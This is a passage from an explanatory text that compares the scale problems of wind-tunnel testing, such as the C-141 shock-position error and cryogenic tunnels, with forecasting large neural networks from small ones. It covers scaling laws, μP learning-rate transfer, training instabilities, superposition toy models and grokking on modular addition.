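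Abe Silverstein of NACA used the tunnel to test three large wings with the Clark Y section and published the results in NACA Report 502 in 1935. The wings had chords of 4, 6 and 8 feet, and he tested them at speeds from 25 to 118 miles an hour. The Reynolds number rose from about 1 million for the smallest wing at the lowest speed to 9 million for the largest at the highest. Near maximum lift the range was narrower, from 1 million to 6 million. Some combinations of size and speed gave the same Reynolds number, such as a 4-foot chord at 100 miles an hour and an 8-foot chord at 50, so an engineer could check whether the Reynolds number accounted for the differences in the results.

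| Property of the Clark Y wing | Change as the Reynolds number rose |
|---|---|
| Drag at zero lift | fell |
| Maximum lift | rose |
| Extra lift for each degree of angle | rose |
| Angle at which lift is zero | moved closer to zero |
| Pitching moment at zero lift | hardly changed |

Drag falls as one would expect from friction. The standard formula for a flat plate with a turbulent boundary layer gives a friction coefficient about a third lower at a Reynolds number of 9 million than at 1 million. A real wing may differ because part of its boundary layer is laminar. The pitching moment at zero lift depends mainly on how pressure is distributed along the curved section, so friction has little effect on it as long as the air follows the surface.

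### The shock wave on the C-141

Thirty years later, the Lockheed C-141 Starlifter, a US Air Force jet transport for troops and cargo, revealed a larger error that affected the pressure itself. The aircraft entered service in May 1964. *Lockheed Martin C-141 Starlifter*, a summary of the aircraft and Langley's research for it, gives a wingspan of 160 feet and a maximum speed of Mach 0.83.

When an aircraft flies at this speed, the air over the top of the wing can accelerate past the speed of sound. It slows down again in a shock wave, a thin front where the pressure jumps. The boundary layer passes through this jump and then through a further rise in pressure towards the back edge of the wing. If it separates from the surface there, the pressures behind the shock change and the shock moves forward. The shock's position therefore depends on the boundary layer, and so on the Reynolds number.

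Loving's *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* compares pressures on a model and on an aircraft identified only as a cargo transport. At Mach 0.75, before any of the flow over the wing became supersonic, the two pressure curves had nearly the same shape. At Mach 0.85 they were very different, with the shock in flight about 20 per cent of the chord further back than on the model. Cahill and Connor's *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (1979), a Lockheed study for NASA, gives the same figure for the C-141. That aircraft's wing had an average chord of about 20 feet, so the shock position predicted from the model was wrong by about four feet.

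The lift acted further back as a result, which tends to push the nose down. To keep the aircraft level, the tail must push down harder, and the wing must then produce more lift to carry that extra load. The changed pressures also alter the forces that bend and twist the wing. Cahill and Connor pointed out that such errors are most likely at high speed, high lift and high dynamic pressure, the conditions engineers must design the structure to withstand. Mach 0.85 was slightly above the aircraft's listed maximum, but designers must allow for conditions beyond ordinary cruising.

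#### Finding the cause

Loving first considered whether the real wing might have bent differently from the model's. He reported that tests with several amounts of twist in the wing had accounted for little of the difference. He then looked at the thickness of the boundary layer relative to the chord. In a turbulent layer, this falls as the fifth root of the Reynolds number rises:

relative thickness ∝ 1 / Re^(1/5)

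Cahill and Connor put the flight Reynolds number at about 72 million, and one of their examples, a C-141 tunnel test, was run at 6 million. The formula gives the model a boundary layer 1.6 times as thick, relative to its chord, as the aircraft's. A thicker layer separates more easily, and the separated air pushes the shock forward.

Experimenters had usually made this worse by gluing a strip of roughness near the front of the model's wing. The strip made the boundary layer turbulent, as most of it is on a large aircraft, but left it too thick. Loving therefore moved the strip back, so that the layer stayed thin and laminar for longer and the turbulent part had less distance to grow. As the strip moved from 7.5 to 50 per cent of the chord, the shock moved back as well. With no strip, the shock was practically where it had been in flight, and the calculated relative thickness of the boundary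 layer at the back edge of the wing matched the aircraft's.

Like Froude with his ship models, Loving matched the ratio that seemed to matter most instead of trying to match them all. With the wing at 2 degrees and Mach 0.85, removing the strip raised the ratio of lift to drag by about 20 per cent and moved the centre of pressure back by 11 per cent. The original test had therefore given too much drag and the wrong balance for the aircraft. Loving called his conclusion tentative and wanted further experiments to confirm it. In the meantime, he advised laboratories to try several strip positions to find out how sensitive a wing was.

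Lockheed tested his explanation more directly in 1975, with a half-span model of the C-141 in a tunnel that could cover Reynolds numbers between those of earlier models and those of flight. Wings bend under load, and tunnel walls deflect the air, so the engineers compared sections of the wing at the same local angle to the stream rather than at the same fuselage angle. They inferred the local angle from the pressure at 30 per cent of the chord. The measurements from the different tunnels and from flight then generally agreed, and the engineers attributed the earlier disagreement entirely to the Reynolds number. Some agreement near the front of the wing was guaranteed by the method, because the pressure there had set the angle, but the method did not fix the position of the shock further back, so agreement there was better evidence.

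### Why extending the curve failed

The 1975 tests also showed that engineers could not have predicted the flight result by extrapolating from the tunnel measurements, because the same few measurements could fit curves that lead to quite different shock positions in flight. At a low angle, the flow hardly separates at any Reynolds number, so the shock moves little. At a medium angle, the flow may separate badly on the model but not at all in flight. The shock then moves back quickly as the Reynolds number rises, and stops once the separation has gone. At a high angle, some separation remains even at full scale.

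Cahill and Connor looked for a quantity that would make these curves alike. They used the pressure at the back edge of the wing as a sign of separation and compared it with

B = [(p₀ / p)√M − A] / √(1 − x)

Here p₀ is the pressure in the undisturbed stream, p the lowest pressure just ahead of the shock, M the Mach number, and x the shock's position as a fraction of the chord. The constant A is fitted separately for each place along the span. The back-edge pressures for many speeds and angles fell close to a single curve when plotted against B. A higher Reynolds number moved this curve by similar amounts on three different wings without changing its shape.

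An engineer could therefore measure the curve in an ordinary tunnel and shift it to the flight Reynolds number to find the pressure at the back edge. Further tests that strengthen or suppress the separation show where the shock lies for each value of that pressure. The engineer can use both results to reconstruct the pressures over the upper surface in flight.

Cahill and Connor applied the method to tunnel data for the C-141 at Reynolds numbers of up to 10 million and compared the result with flight at 72 million. The match was reasonably good, and they considered it accurate enough for calculating loads. But they had also used C-141 measurements to help establish how far to shift the curves, so this was not an independent prediction. They had found the formula for B by trial and error and did not claim to understand fully why it worked. In one set of data, perhaps 15 per cent of the points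 strayed noticeably from the curve. They also lacked the tunnel data to check the scale effect on the newest type of high-speed wing.

### Cold nitrogen

Their method was partly a stopgap until tunnels could reach the Reynolds numbers of large jets at the right Mach number. Compressed air alone could do this, but only with very heavy loads on the model. At a given Mach number,

dynamic pressure = 0.7 × gas pressure × M²

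so twelve times the gas pressure means twelve times the force. Temperature does not appear in the formula. Cooling the gas therefore raises the Reynolds number without increasing the load, and the stream can move more slowly at the same Mach number because the speed of sound falls.

Suppose a model has a Reynolds number of 6 million at Mach 0.85 in ordinary air at one atmosphere. Raising that to 72 million by pressure alone takes 12 atmospheres. Cooling the gas to −157°C raises the Reynolds number about 3.5 times, so the tunnel needs only 3.4 atmospheres. The force on the model is then 3.4 times its original value instead of 12, and the fan needs less than a fifth of the power it would need with the warm, compressed gas, although the coolant is an additional expense.

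NASA's National Transonic Facility at Langley, built in the early 1980s, works on this principle. Nozzles spray liquid nitrogen into the circuit ahead of the fan, where it evaporates and cools the stream to as low as −157°C. The test section is 8.2 feet square, and models tested there include the Boeing 767 and 777 and the Space Shuttle.

Cooling also helps separate causes that were mixed together in the C-141 tests. If the staff hold the gas pressure and Mach number constant and change only the temperature, the load on the model stays the same and its wing bends by nearly the same amount. Any change in the coefficients is then mostly due to the Reynolds number. The model's supports and the tunnel walls still cause errors, and the thinner boundary layer makes small surface flaws matter more.

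### Which predictions held up

Tunnels have predicted lift at moderate angles fairly well, and also wing pressures when the flow stays attached and subsonic. They have been worse at predicting drag, maximum lift and anything that depends on where the flow separates. Taylor had already noticed part of this pattern in tests of three wing sections in the variable-density tunnel, where scale affected drag more than lift and the thick section more than the thin one. Tunnel predictions of pitching moment have been good in some cases and poor in others. The moment hardly changed with scale on the Clark Y at zero lift, but the prediction for the C-141 was badly wrong once the shock had moved.

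Compressibility can matter even during landing, because at high lift the air speeds up greatly around the front of a wing. In *Investigations into the effects of scale and compressibility on lift and drag*, Fiddes, Kirby and colleagues used a pressurised five-metre tunnel at Farnborough to separate the effects of the Reynolds and Mach numbers, which made extrapolation to full size more reliable.

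### Combining tunnel, computer and flight

Engineers today seldom apply one correction to a whole aircraft. Barlow, Rae and Pope, in *Low Speed Wind Tunnel Testing*, a standard textbook, treat the scale effects on drag, lift, flaps, pitching moment and stability separately. Computer simulations of the flow now supply many of the corrections. A common method is to simulate the model in the tunnel and the aircraft in flight, and add the difference to the measurement:

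C(flight) ≈ C(measured in tunnel) + C(simulated flight) − C(simulated tunnel)

If the measured drag coefficient is 0.0260, and the simulations give 0.0265 for the tunnel and 0.0238 for flight, the predicted flight value is the measurement minus the simulated difference of 0.0027, or 0.0233. The tunnel simulation is 0.0005 too high, but this error cancels out if the flight simulation is too high by the same amount. If the error changes with the Reynolds number, the change carries over into the prediction. Simulations are least dependable when the flow separates, and the correction can also be largest then.

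Flight tests then check the combined prediction. Engineers calculate a jet's thrust from pressures and temperatures inside the engine and from earlier ground tests, so the drag measured in flight includes any error in the thrust. If the flight results and the prediction still differ after engineers allow for this error, they adjust the aircraft's aerodynamic data and often apply the same adjustment to the next similar design. They have no earlier adjustment to apply to a new kind of wing until it has flown.

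## Predicting large neural networks from small ones

Neural networks have no Reynolds number, and dimensional analysis gives no reason to expect small and large ones to behave alike. Munk argued for dynamic similarity on the grounds that someone without a ruler could not tell a large flow from a small one. His argument does not carry over to networks, because their size is a count of parameters, which requires no ruler. Networks with 100 million and 10 billion parameters differ in a dimensionless number, as two flows with different Reynolds numbers do, and no choice of units removes the difference.

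AI developers still have to plan large networks from small ones, because they can seldom afford to train the largest more than once. They fit curves to the performance of small networks and extend the curves to larger sizes. They also use rules for changing the training settings with network size, and these rules come closer to dynamic similarity than the curves do.

### Scaling laws

Developers most often forecast a network's loss. If a language model gave probability p to the token (the word or part of a word) that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p nats. Developers average this over text they left out of the training data. An average of 2.88 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 5.6 per cent for the right token, and 2.42 nats to 8.9 per cent.

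A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as the network and its training grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in common notation is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Developers find all five constants by fitting the formula to networks they have already trained.

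Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, a total known as compute and written C. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more parameters and more text. With the best choice at every budget, the formula reduces to

L = E + K / C^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

Suppose a developer trains three networks with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.60, 3.20 and 2.88. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80 per cent as much. If the formula holds, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 80 per cent as much as the one before. The next two should lower it by 0.256 and 0.205, so the forecast for 10,000 units is 2.42. Subtracting the sum of all further reductions from 2.88 gives a floor E of 1.60.

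Suppose the middle network had come out at 3.21 because of an unlucky random start. The two gains become 0.39 and 0.33, the forecast drops to 2.36, and the floor drops to 1.07. An error of 0.01 nats in one run thus shifts the forecast by about 0.05 and the floor by more than 0.5. Real fits use dozens of runs, which helps, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that any error in the exponent still grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured runs.

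In aeronautical terms, a scaling law extrapolates the unknown function F beyond the range where it has been measured. Extrapolation failed for the shock wave on the C-141, but it has a much better record of predicting the loss of neural networks.

### How far the forecasts have reached

The best-known forecast was for GPT-4, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss, L, from its training compute, C. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to networks trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results from that run, and measured loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data. It described the forecast as highly accurate, but outsiders could not check it because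 OpenAI did not publish the numerical error or GPT-4's size and compute.

The staff also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval test, using networks trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

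By 2026 the Marin Community, which develops language models in public, had published a forecast that others could examine. The page for one of its Delphi networks, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, summarizes the result, which Will Held and the community reported in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. They registered the forecast in advance for a network with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, which took 10²³ operations, and based it on networks that took at most a 300th as many. The error was within 0.2 per cent. The larger network still used only about a third of the compute of GPT-3, the frontier model of 2020.

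*Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods of forecasting the loss of seven large runs from the same 81 small ones, which used up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations each. The Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources. The usual scaling formula had an error of 0.149 nats, eight times as large. A newer method, which uses machine learning to correct the formula, had an error of only 0.009 nats, but it was applied after the large runs had finished, so this was not strictly a forecast. Although the Delphi networks' loss was predictable, a competent team using the standard formula could easily have made a poor forecast.

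Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a reason for this. They fitted the five-constant formula in the standard way to four published series of networks, including Delphi, then searched for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. The factors are so large partly because the loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the worked example, the gap between the forecasts of 2.42 and 2.36 corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Poor fitting caused only some of the disagreement. On artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Cahill and Connor had met the same difficulty when several curves fitted a few tunnel measurements but predicted very different shock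 positions in flight.

Percentage errors also need some care, because the loss includes a floor that no network can get below. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports forecasts within 1 per cent of the measured loss for five networks trained on particle physics data, with up to 113 times the compute of the fitted runs. But the measured loss fell by only 3.5 per cent from the smallest network to the largest, from 0.7859 to 0.7583. The error for the largest network was 0.0016, about 6 per cent of that fall, which is still good. The error for the smallest was 0.0052, nearly a fifth of the fall.

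### When small networks are badly tuned

A developer who compares networks of different sizes has to choose training settings for each one, and poor choices can look like an effect of size. The two most influential studies of scaling contradicted each other. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, concluded that both should grow at the same rate. By then, developers had trained several large models on too little text. According to Lourie and colleagues, later researchers traced the contradiction to details such as which parameters to count and how to tune the smallest networks. Hoffmann's analysis has attracted criticism too, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the disputed details mattered and concluded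 that developers can still rely on its recommendation.

Lourie and colleagues measured the effect of tuning. They fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on networks of up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen combinations of settings per size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a developer tries only a few combinations at each size, the smallest networks will tend to be the worst tuned, and the fitted curve will have the wrong slope.

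Thorough tuning is cheap at small scale, which is encouraging for researchers with little money. They estimate that a single run with a billion parameters costs as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But thorough tuning did not make long extrapolations safe. When they fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 small runs each, the laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because each gave a different floor.

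### Settings that stay right as a network widens

Nobody can try 256 combinations of settings on a frontier model, so developers need to know how the best settings change with model size. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the loss can grow without limit.

In 2021 and 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a solution called maximal update parametrization, or μP. It is a set of rules for adjusting the initial parameters and the learning rate according to a network's width, which is the number of activations in each layer.

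In a layer of width d, each unit adds up d activations, each multiplied by a parameter called a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. If the activations are about 1, the sum is about √d times a typical weight. To keep the sum the same size in a wider network, the initial weights must shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

The changes made by training don't cancel in this way, because they push the sum in a direction that reduces the error. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so the sum can change by about dη. The learning rate must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/d.

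Suppose a developer finds that a learning rate of 0.008 works best at width 256 and wants to train a network of width 4,096. The new network is 16 times as wide, so its hidden layers should start with weights a quarter as large and use a learning rate of 0.0005. With the old learning rate, each step could change the sums its neurons compute 16 times as much as in the small network. The input and output layers follow slightly different rules.

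*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) gives the three conditions from which the rules follow. As the network gets wider, the sums in each layer must keep a stable size at the start of training, and the network's output and internal features must keep a stable size during training. The method is named for making updates as large as possible while meeting these conditions. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes it as holding the ratio of updates to weights steady, which is correct if both are measured by their effect on a layer's output.

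μP is the closest thing neural networks have to dynamic similarity. The developer adjusts one quantity to compensate for a change in another, as Munk adjusted density to compensate for length, so that a ratio governing the process stays the same. Equal Reynolds numbers make the drag coefficients equal, but μP only keeps the best settings the same. The wide network should end up with a lower loss than the narrow one, and μP does not predict how much lower.

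Tests have mostly confirmed that the settings transfer. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025), the best learning rate fell with width under the standard scheme and stayed the same under μP. Settings from a small network worked poorly under the standard scheme once the width exceeded 256. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, also found that the best learning rate stayed the same under μP, but the networks reached no lower loss than with the standard scheme and were just as sensitive to a wrong learning rate. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the learning rate transfers, but for simplified networks that only multiply and add, which can't compute even the six-parameter example.

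#### Depth, data and other dimensions

Developers make networks deeper as well as wider, and depth is harder to handle. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains that extra layers change the number of paths through a network and how contributions accumulate along them. It builds on an earlier result in which the learning rate varies as the number of layers to the power −3/2, so a network with four times as many layers needs an eighth of the learning rate. Other schemes give different rules, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls transfer across depth unsettled for some of them. In the type of network it studied, the best learning rate did not transfer under the original design but transferred almost perfectly after a redesign.

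The Marin Community also adjusted the learning rate for the amount of training text, multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Ten times as much text halves the learning rate, and the 600 billion tokens of the largest Delphi network reduce it to about a fifth of its value at T₀. The exponent 0.3 summarizes a trend without explaining it, so it is more like Munk and Diehl's exponents for drag than like the 1/d rule.

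Researchers have extended μP to networks that use only some of their parts for each token, and to networks for physical simulations. However, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP's transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) warns that μP generally doesn't cover settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay.

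An alternative is to measure how the best settings change with scale and extend the trend, as with a scaling law. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tried this on a run with 16 times the compute of the tuning budget. Settings from the fitted trends gave clearly better results than settings copied unchanged from a smaller network.

### Making a small network fail like a large one

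Even with good settings, some large networks fail in ways that developers have not seen at smaller sizes. Several teams reported that a large network's loss began to rise during training, although smaller networks with the same settings trained normally. Few outsiders could study the problem, because reproducing it seemed to require a large network.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced training failures of large networks in small ones by raising the learning rate. One of these failures occurs in the attention heads. A head multiplies a list of numbers for one word, the query, with a similar list for each other word, the key, to get a score for each word. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the scores become very large, one word gets nearly the whole share, and training breaks down. Another team had already seen this failure in an image network with 22 billion parameters.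 With a high learning rate, Wortsman and colleagues saw the same growth in scores in networks whose sizes differed by a factor of a thousand.

The team that trained the image network had fixed the problem by rescaling the queries and keys before comparing them. The same fix worked in the small networks. It also allowed a network with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3, roughly a thousand times higher than a typical one. A second failure, in the network's output scores, also appeared in a network with only 2.4 million parameters, and the fix used in large networks worked there too. A loss can rise for many reasons, so the success of the same fixes in small and large networks is better evidence of a shared cause than the rising loss alone.

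Wortsman and colleagues then predicted a failure. Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to this score against network size, which implied that at a learning rate of 0.01 the score would pass 10,000 in a network with 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that network without the cure, and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted value. To check that large scores alone could harm a network, they forced large scores on one with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 the network did worse than one with no attention at all.

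Like the variable-density tunnel, the method reproduces full-size conditions in a small model. Munk could not make the model larger, so he raised the density of the air until friction mattered as little as it does in flight. Wortsman and colleagues kept the network small and raised the learning rate until the attention scores grew as large as in a big network.

But Munk could calculate the density he needed, and at that density the whole flow matches, as far as it depends on the Reynolds number. No formula gives the learning rate at which a network with 10 million parameters matches one with 5 billion, and a high learning rate reproduces only certain failures, much as Wieselsberger's screen imitated only some effects of a higher Reynolds number. Wortsman and colleagues also studied only failures that develop slowly, not the sudden jumps in loss that developers see in some large runs.

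Wortsman and colleagues found that larger networks were more sensitive to the learning rate, even with the cure in place, while Lourie and colleagues found larger networks easier to tune. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the damage over a thousandfold range of learning rates, including very high ones at which large networks do badly. Lourie and colleagues counted how many combinations of several settings performed close to the best. A larger network may have more good settings and still lose more performance with a bad one.

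### Choosing training data and predicting test scores

Developers often need to rank their options rather than predict a number, as when they want to know which of several collections of training text will produce the best large network. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small networks can be used to make this choice correctly. They trained 1,050 networks on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random starts. They judged which collection was better by how the largest networks scored on ten multiple-choice tests.

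Results from networks with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two text collections would train the better billion-parameter network in about 80 per cent of cases. About 60 of the 300 possible pairs were therefore wrong, compared with 150 expected from tossing a coin. Each network had 100 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of network size, and a full 150-million-parameter run uses about 2 per cent of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Some of the wrong choices probably did little harm, because two billion-parameter networks trained on the same text could differ by 2 percentage points by chance, so many pairs must have been nearly tied.

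The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and comparing the forecasts. None chose better than ranking the networks at one size with the same compute. Extending 25 noisy curves adds errors, which a comparison at one size avoids as long as the curves don't cross. NACA's engineers similarly trusted comparisons between wing sections more than the absolute drag, but the error from the struts grew with thickness, so comparisons between thin and thick sections could be wrong too. Magnusson and colleagues could check their small-model rankings only against networks of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

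Accuracy also depended heavily on the test. Small networks predicted results on easy science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but their predictions for one set of yes-or-no questions hardly beat chance.

Test scores are harder to predict than loss, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probabilities of the wrong answers. A network answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Suppose a larger network raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. Its score on the question drops from 1 to 0 even though its loss on the right answer has improved.

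In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that test performance plotted against loss, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

Other researchers have had more success with shorter extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports forecasts of test accuracy for networks with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fit left out networks that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy. The method therefore helps with tests on which smaller networks have already made progress, but it doesn't help predict when progress will begin.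 For the Delphi networks, most test scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the probabilities of the right answers improved steadily. The Delphi team forecast those probabilities, then converted them into scores using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

### Loss and internal mechanisms

The rules that work best concern loss, training settings and stability. An accurate forecast of the loss gives a researcher very little help in judging whether a circuit found in a small network also exists in a large one. The loss is an average over many tokens, so a rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 5 nats. Removing it would raise the average loss by 0.000005 nats, which is about a thousandth of the error in a forecast that misses a loss of 2.4 nats by 0.2 per cent. Common behaviours affect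 the average more, but two networks can predict the same word equally well by different computations.

μP does concern the inside of a network, but only the size of its activations and how much they change. It keeps a wide network's features changing as much during training as a narrow one's, without determining what the features represent.

Researchers can, however, forecast an internal quantity if they can measure it the same way at every size, as Wortsman and colleagues did with attention scores. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained networks to pass part of their computation through a layer of labelled concepts, to make them understandable. They measured, for example, how well the layer recognized each concept and how much of a prediction depended on it. All the measures improved with compute. From small networks, the team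 closely predicted three of the four measures for a network with 8 billion parameters, and predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats. But the designers had supplied the labels and built the same kind of layer into every network. An ordinary network has no such layer, so researchers must first find its features and then establish whether a feature in one network corresponds to a feature in another.

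## What experiments on toy networks have found

Researchers choose the features for a toy network when they design its task, so they don't have to search for them. They can then see where each feature ends up in the trained network.

### Five features in two dimensions

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions (separate numbers in a layer's list of activations) by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether ordinary training can produce this. Their toy network squeezes a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to recover it:

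h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x holds n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The table of parameters W turns them into the m numbers of h, where m is smaller than n. The same table with its rows and columns exchanged, Wᵀ, turns h back into n numbers. The network then adds a constant from the list b to each, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0, like the unit in the six-parameter example. Training reduces the error

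L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

summed over all features and training examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, so with two dimensions a researcher can draw the directions as arrows. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on five features of different importance and varied their sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an example. An absent feature has the value 0, and a present one has a random value between 0 and 1. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

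Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with the value 1. Before ReLU, the network recovers 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and longer arrows with negative constants can remove the remaining interference. With arrows of length 1.203 and constants of −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. But if two features that aren't neighbours both have the value 1, the same network outputs 0 for both of them and 0.45 for the feature between them, which is absent. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more occur together in only 8 per cent of examples, so such mistakes add little to the average error.

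The simplest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters so much. Let p be the probability that a feature is present. The network can store one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The second option fails only when both features are present. The average errors are

one feature stored: p/3 − p²/4

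both stored: p²/3

If both features are always present, storing only one gives an error of 0.083, compared with 0.333 for storing both. If each is present 10 per cent of the time, storing both gives about a ninth of the error of storing one (0.0033 compared with 0.031). The two options are equally good when each feature is present with probability 4/7.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance in this two-feature case. The networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, as the theory predicted. The pentagon also broke up suddenly when one of five otherwise equal features became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. The network dropped that feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. As with the drag crisis, a smooth curve fitted to measurements on one side of the switch would not predict it.

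The results changed little with size, at least over a small range. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved like an enlarged version of one with 20 features and 5 dimensions. But the larger network has only 1,680 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 74,000 times as many. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which used a similar network with 1,000 features, found that weight decay, a training setting, changes the degree of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial state, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but not all of them, from one in which it represents them all.

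Superposition can also support computation. A network needs two units to calculate the absolute value of one feature exactly, so 40 units can do this for 20 features. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 units on 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the units approximated the absolute values of more than 20 of them, with each unit contributing to several.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence about real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real networks. As support, they noted that in InceptionV1, an image network, more units respond to unrelated things in the later layers, where features are presumably rarer. That fits the theory, though other causes could also produce such units. They described the geometric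 patterns, however, as seeming "too elegant to be true", and in one experiment they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed only the best. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, still calls superposition a hypothesis. Researchers now use tools called sparse autoencoders to look for overlapping features in real language models.

### Addition on a circle

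In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 at 113. The network had one layer, with 4 attention heads and 512 units, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

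Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. The attention heads and units then combine these values according to two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

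sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 after wrapping around. With k = 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6 degrees, so 50 lies at 70.1 degrees on the circle and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The first rule gives

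0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.79

and the second gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies. The answer 17 therefore scores 1. But 25 lies at 35.0 degrees, only 3.2 degrees away, and scores 0.998, which is dangerously close. The network avoids confusing them by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only 1.4.

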